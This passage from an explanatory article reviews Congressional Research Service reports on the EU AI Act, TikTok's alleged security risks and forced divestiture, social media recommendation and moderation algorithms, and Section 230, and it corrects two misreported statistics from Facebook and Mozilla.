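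Harris also compares the United States with three other governments. As of June 2025, Britain had no general AI law and left existing regulators to apply five broad principles, such as fairness and transparency. China had targeted rules, including 2023 measures on generative AI that cover personal data, and the state heavily supported the industry. The European Union had gone furthest with its AI Act, which bans some uses, sets strict requirements for high-risk ones and allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Some critics said the Act was too weak to protect people's rights, while others blamed it for high costs and delayed products.

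The AI Act was still a proposal when Busch suggested that Congress study it. Harris's account clarifies what Congress could take from it. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training data, including a summary of its content. It doesn't replace a privacy law, since Europeans get their right to deletion from the General Data Protection Regulation. California passed its own disclosure law for training data in 2024. One woman's page from 2008 probably won't appear in a summary, but the summary might at least show her which datasets to search. Without that, she would have little reason to use a right to opt out or delete.

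## The reports on TikTok and social media algorithms

Busch also covered TikTok, the Chinese-owned app for sharing short videos, and the algorithms that social media companies use. Two weeks after the April 2024 report, Congress passed a law to force TikTok's sale, but it has done much less about algorithms.

### The TikTok note of March 2023

The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok* (2023) is dated 29 March, six days after TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, testified to a House committee. TikTok claimed more than 150 million US users. Its parent company, ByteDance, is headquartered in Beijing.

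Busch describes two alleged risks. Chinese law lets the government compel companies operating in China to hand over data, which could include data about Americans. The government might also influence what TikTok shows its American users to spread propaganda or censor criticism. TikTok denied the allegations.

TikTok responded with Project Texas, a $1.5 billion plan to separate US user data from ByteDance's staff and operations in China. The American company Oracle provided the cloud storage and was reportedly auditing TikTok's algorithms. BuzzFeed had reported in 2022 that ByteDance employees in China repeatedly accessed nonpublic data about US users.

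Chew also cited research from the University of Toronto, which he said had found no overt transmission of data to the Chinese government. The researchers objected that they had "no visibility" into what happened to data once it reached TikTok's servers. They were right, because a study of what the app sends from a phone can't detect an employee in Beijing opening a file on a server. Their work therefore didn't settle whether the Chinese government had obtained user data.

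Some researchers thought that any threat from TikTok applied to all social media. This is a reasonable point about how much data the app collects, but it doesn't address the concern about Beijing's legal power over ByteDance.

Busch lists four options for Congress:

- **A total ban.** Congress would have to decide what new powers the government needed, whether a ban was technically feasible, and whether it raised free speech problems under the First Amendment.
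- **A forced sale.** The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign deals for security risks, might require ByteDance to sell TikTok to a US company. This could affect competition.
- **Wider technology rules.** The RESTRICT Act, a Senate bill, would have let the Secretary of Commerce review and prohibit certain technology transactions with foreign entities.
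- **A privacy law.** This could limit data collection by TikTok and its American competitors alike.

### Recommendation, moderation and "algorithms"

The Congressional Research Service's *Social Media Algorithms* (2023), a two-page In Focus by Busch, distinguishes two kinds of system. Recommendation systems use people's past activity and other data to choose and rank what each person sees. Moderation systems look for illegal or unwanted content so that the platform can remove it, stop it from earning money or show it to fewer people. The two overlap because platforms show a post to fewer people by ranking it lower, so a law that restricted ranking could also interfere with moderation.

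Busch also warns that "algorithm" and "AI" are not synonyms. An algorithm is any sequence of steps that a computer follows to perform a task, and only some algorithms use AI's predictive methods. Sorting posts from newest to oldest, for example, takes an algorithm but no AI. A carelessly drafted bill on "algorithms" could cover the chronological feed that many critics would prefer, while a bill on "AI" could miss a simple ranking formula that promotes angry posts. Some policymakers instead write about "automated systems" or focus on outcomes such as discrimination, regardless of the technology that causes them.

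Some critics worry that platforms amplify harmful content by ranking posts on engagement. Documents that a former Facebook employee leaked in 2021 showed that the company gave emotional reactions, including anger, more weight than likes. Outsiders can also exploit these systems. The *New York Times* found that Chinese information campaigns used bot-like accounts to like and repost government messages, which could make algorithms more likely to recommend them.

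Other critics complain that platforms remove or hide lawful speech. Others think moderation catches too little, especially in languages other than English, for which a company may lack training data or fluent staff. All of these complaints can be true of the same platform. An inaccurate filter misses some harmful posts and removes some harmless ones, and making it stricter usually means it misses fewer harmful posts but removes more harmless ones.

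### Two figures that don't match their sources

Busch writes that 64% of users who joined extremist groups on Facebook did so because of the company's recommendation tools. The figure comes from a *Wall Street Journal* article by Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020), *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, which quotes an internal Facebook presentation from 2016. But in the presentation, the figure is a percentage of "all extremist group joins", not of users. If ten people each joined one extremist group they found by searching, and one person joined ten that Facebook recommended, recommendations would account for half of the joins but only one of the eleven users.

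The 64% figure may also apply only to Germany. Horwitz and Seetharaman quote it while describing research on large German political groups, and The Jakarta Post's *Facebook denies sidelining research on site's divisiveness* (2020) applies it to those groups. Other employees told the *Journal* that the problem was not unique to Germany. Facebook said it had learned a lot since 2016, and its integrity chief, Guy Rosen, accused the newspaper of ignoring the company's efforts. The figure is still striking because Facebook's own researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate it, but it was seven years old when Busch used it and is weak evidence about American users in 2023.

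The other error is much larger. Busch writes that 12% of the content YouTube's algorithms recommend violates the company's standards. The figure comes from Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) and applies only to videos that volunteers had reported regretting watching. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, recruited more than 37,000 volunteers to install an extension for reporting such videos, and they sent in 3,362 reports. Research assistants reviewed about a third of these, and Mozilla estimated that 12.2% of the reported videos should not be on YouTube or should not be recommended under the platform's guidelines.

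The volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched, and most of the reported videos did not fail the review. People don't report every bad video, so the true rate of violations could be higher. But YouTube estimated that about 17 of every 10,000 views went to videos that broke its rules. Busch's figure would mean 1,200 of every 10,000 recommendations, about 70 times YouTube's estimate.

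Mozilla's data does support a weaker claim. Volunteers reported recommended videos more often than videos they had searched for (13.9 versus 9.6 per 10,000). They also reported more videos in countries where English is not the main language (17.5 versus 11.0), which fits the concern about moderation in other languages. But the volunteers were not a random sample of YouTube users, and Mozilla acknowledges that cultural differences in reporting could explain some of the gap between countries.

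### Section 230

Section 230, a 1996 law, broadly shields online services from liability for what their users post and for their own decisions to remove posts. It is less clear how far the law should protect recommendations, because platforms choose whom to show posts to even though they don't write them.

Busch reports that before 2023, courts had held that Section 230 covers recommendation algorithms. That year, the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which both concerned whether social media companies could be liable for recommending terrorist content. The Court ruled that the companies' conduct did not amount to aiding and abetting terrorism under the relevant law, so it did not decide whether Section 230 protected them.

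Congress could change the law. An earlier House bill would have removed the protection for recommendation algorithms in certain lawsuits about terrorism or civil rights. Busch warns that such changes could lead platforms to moderate too much or too little. A company that fears lawsuits over harmful posts might remove anything doubtful, including lawful speech. If the law instead made companies liable for posts they had reviewed, some might review fewer. Large platforms could also afford the lawsuits more easily than new competitors.

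Busch mentions narrower options, such as banning recommendation algorithms for children, limiting the personal data these algorithms use, or requiring companies to disclose how the algorithms work and submit to outside audits. Any such law would need a carefully chosen scope, since search engines, online shops and music services use recommendation algorithms too.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that Facebook and YouTube make protected expressive choices when they select and arrange other people's posts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Media* (2025). This makes it harder to regulate rankings directly. But it also gave plaintiffs an argument against Section 230, which protects companies from liability for other people's content, not for their own expression. A federal appeals court accepted that argument in August 2024 in *Anderson v. TikTok*,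 a case about a dangerous "challenge" video recommended to a ten-year-old girl. Appeals courts largely upheld disclosure rules in Texas and Florida, but another ruled against California's requirement that companies report on risks to children. In February 2025, Congress was still considering whether to amend Section 230. It is unconfirmed whether it has done so since.

### The April 2024 report and the divestiture law

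The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok* (2024) is a much longer report, with eleven contributors. Busch coordinated it with Michael Sutherland, a trade analyst, and Peter Benson, a lawyer, so its contents are the team's work.

The report explains how China might exert control over ByteDance. A company backed by a Chinese government fund owns 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and has a seat on its board. Some experts call this a "golden share" because they think it gives the government far more influence than 1% normally would. China also added social media algorithms to its export controls in August 2020, so it could try to block a sale that included TikTok's algorithm.

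The team could say more about Project Texas than Busch had a year earlier. TikTok had told Congress that data centers in China held at least seven years of data related to paid US creators. News reports described disputes with Oracle over access to TikTok's source code. Some experts argued that storing data in the United States would not be enough if ByteDance's employees could still access it from Beijing.

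The report contains at least two mistakes. It says that musical.ly, the app that ByteDance bought and turned into TikTok, had about 100,000 monthly US users at the time of the purchase. A later Congressional Research Service brief, *TikTok and China's Digital Platforms* (2026), gives 80 million, which is far more plausible if the purchase helped TikTok grow rapidly. The report's summary also says that President Biden rescinded some of President Trump's earlier TikTok measures in January 2021, while the main text correctly dates this to June.

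The most useful part is the analysis of a bill that the House had passed in March 2024. The bill would ban app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control, though it would not directly order ByteDance to sell. Penalties could reach $5,000 per US user, so an app store that kept serving all 170 million of TikTok's claimed US users could in theory owe $850 billion. That would give companies such as Apple and Google a strong reason to comply.

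The team also described the likely constitutional challenges. Judges had already blocked Montana's TikTok ban and federal restrictions on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, partly on free speech grounds. The team saw less support for TikTok's other arguments. Courts rarely strike down laws as bills of attainder, which punish a named person or company without trial, and national security concerns would make it harder to win compensation for lost property.

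Congress enacted a version of the bill later that month. According to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok* (2025), an update of the report, the final law gave ByteDance 270 days to sell, rather than the 180 in the House bill, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. TikTok, ByteDance and some users sued. A federal appeals court rejected all their claims in December 2024, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear only the free speech claims. On 17 January 2025 it ruled that the law did not violate the challengers' First Amendment rights. Of the two risks in Busch's 2023 note, the Court relied on the risk to Americans' data rather than possible Chinese influence over content.

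The February 2025 update calls Busch a "former CRS Analyst" who had co-coordinated earlier versions. Busch had therefore left the post by then.

### TikTok's position in late 2026

The ban took effect on 19 January 2025, but the next day President Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce it for 75 days. Later that year Trump approved a divestiture. TikTok signed a deal for a new US joint venture in December, as NewsRadio 910 WLTP's *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture* (2025) reported.

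According to the Congressional Research Service brief of August 2026, Americans own most of the joint venture and control it. ByteDance and its affiliates keep 19.9%, just below the 20% stake that the law uses as one test of foreign control. The venture licenses a copy of TikTok's algorithm from ByteDance, which still owns the underlying technology.

The license is the weakest part of the deal. The law requires that TikTok have no "operational relationship" with entities under a foreign adversary's control, and the President decides whether a deal meets that test. A copy of the algorithm that American engineers inspect, retrain and maintain could greatly reduce ByteDance's influence over what people see, but much of the original concern remains if they depend on ByteDance for updates. Some members of Congress have questioned the continuing ties with ByteDance.

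The deal has also reopened the argument over Congress's 2022 ban on TikTok on government devices. In July 2026 the Justice Department cleared the way for the app's return, and one senator objected, as Combs (2026) reported in *Senator says US DOJ's TikTok decision is 'deeply concerning'*. The administration has since lifted the restrictions, according to Sunil (2026) in *Trump lifts TikTok ban on federal devices after ownership transfer*. *bytedance*, a collection of posts by Masnick, Bode and Gellis on the technology site Techdirt, includes the counterargument that the 2022 law is still in force and names TikTok itself. Techdirt had long dismissed the alleged dangers of TikTok, so it was unlikely to be looking for a reason to keep the ban.

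Congress did less to pursue the privacy option in Busch's 2023 note. A companion to the divestiture law bars data brokers from transferring Americans' sensitive personal data to foreign adversaries, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. But Congress still has not passed a comprehensive privacy law that would limit what TikTok's new American owners collect.
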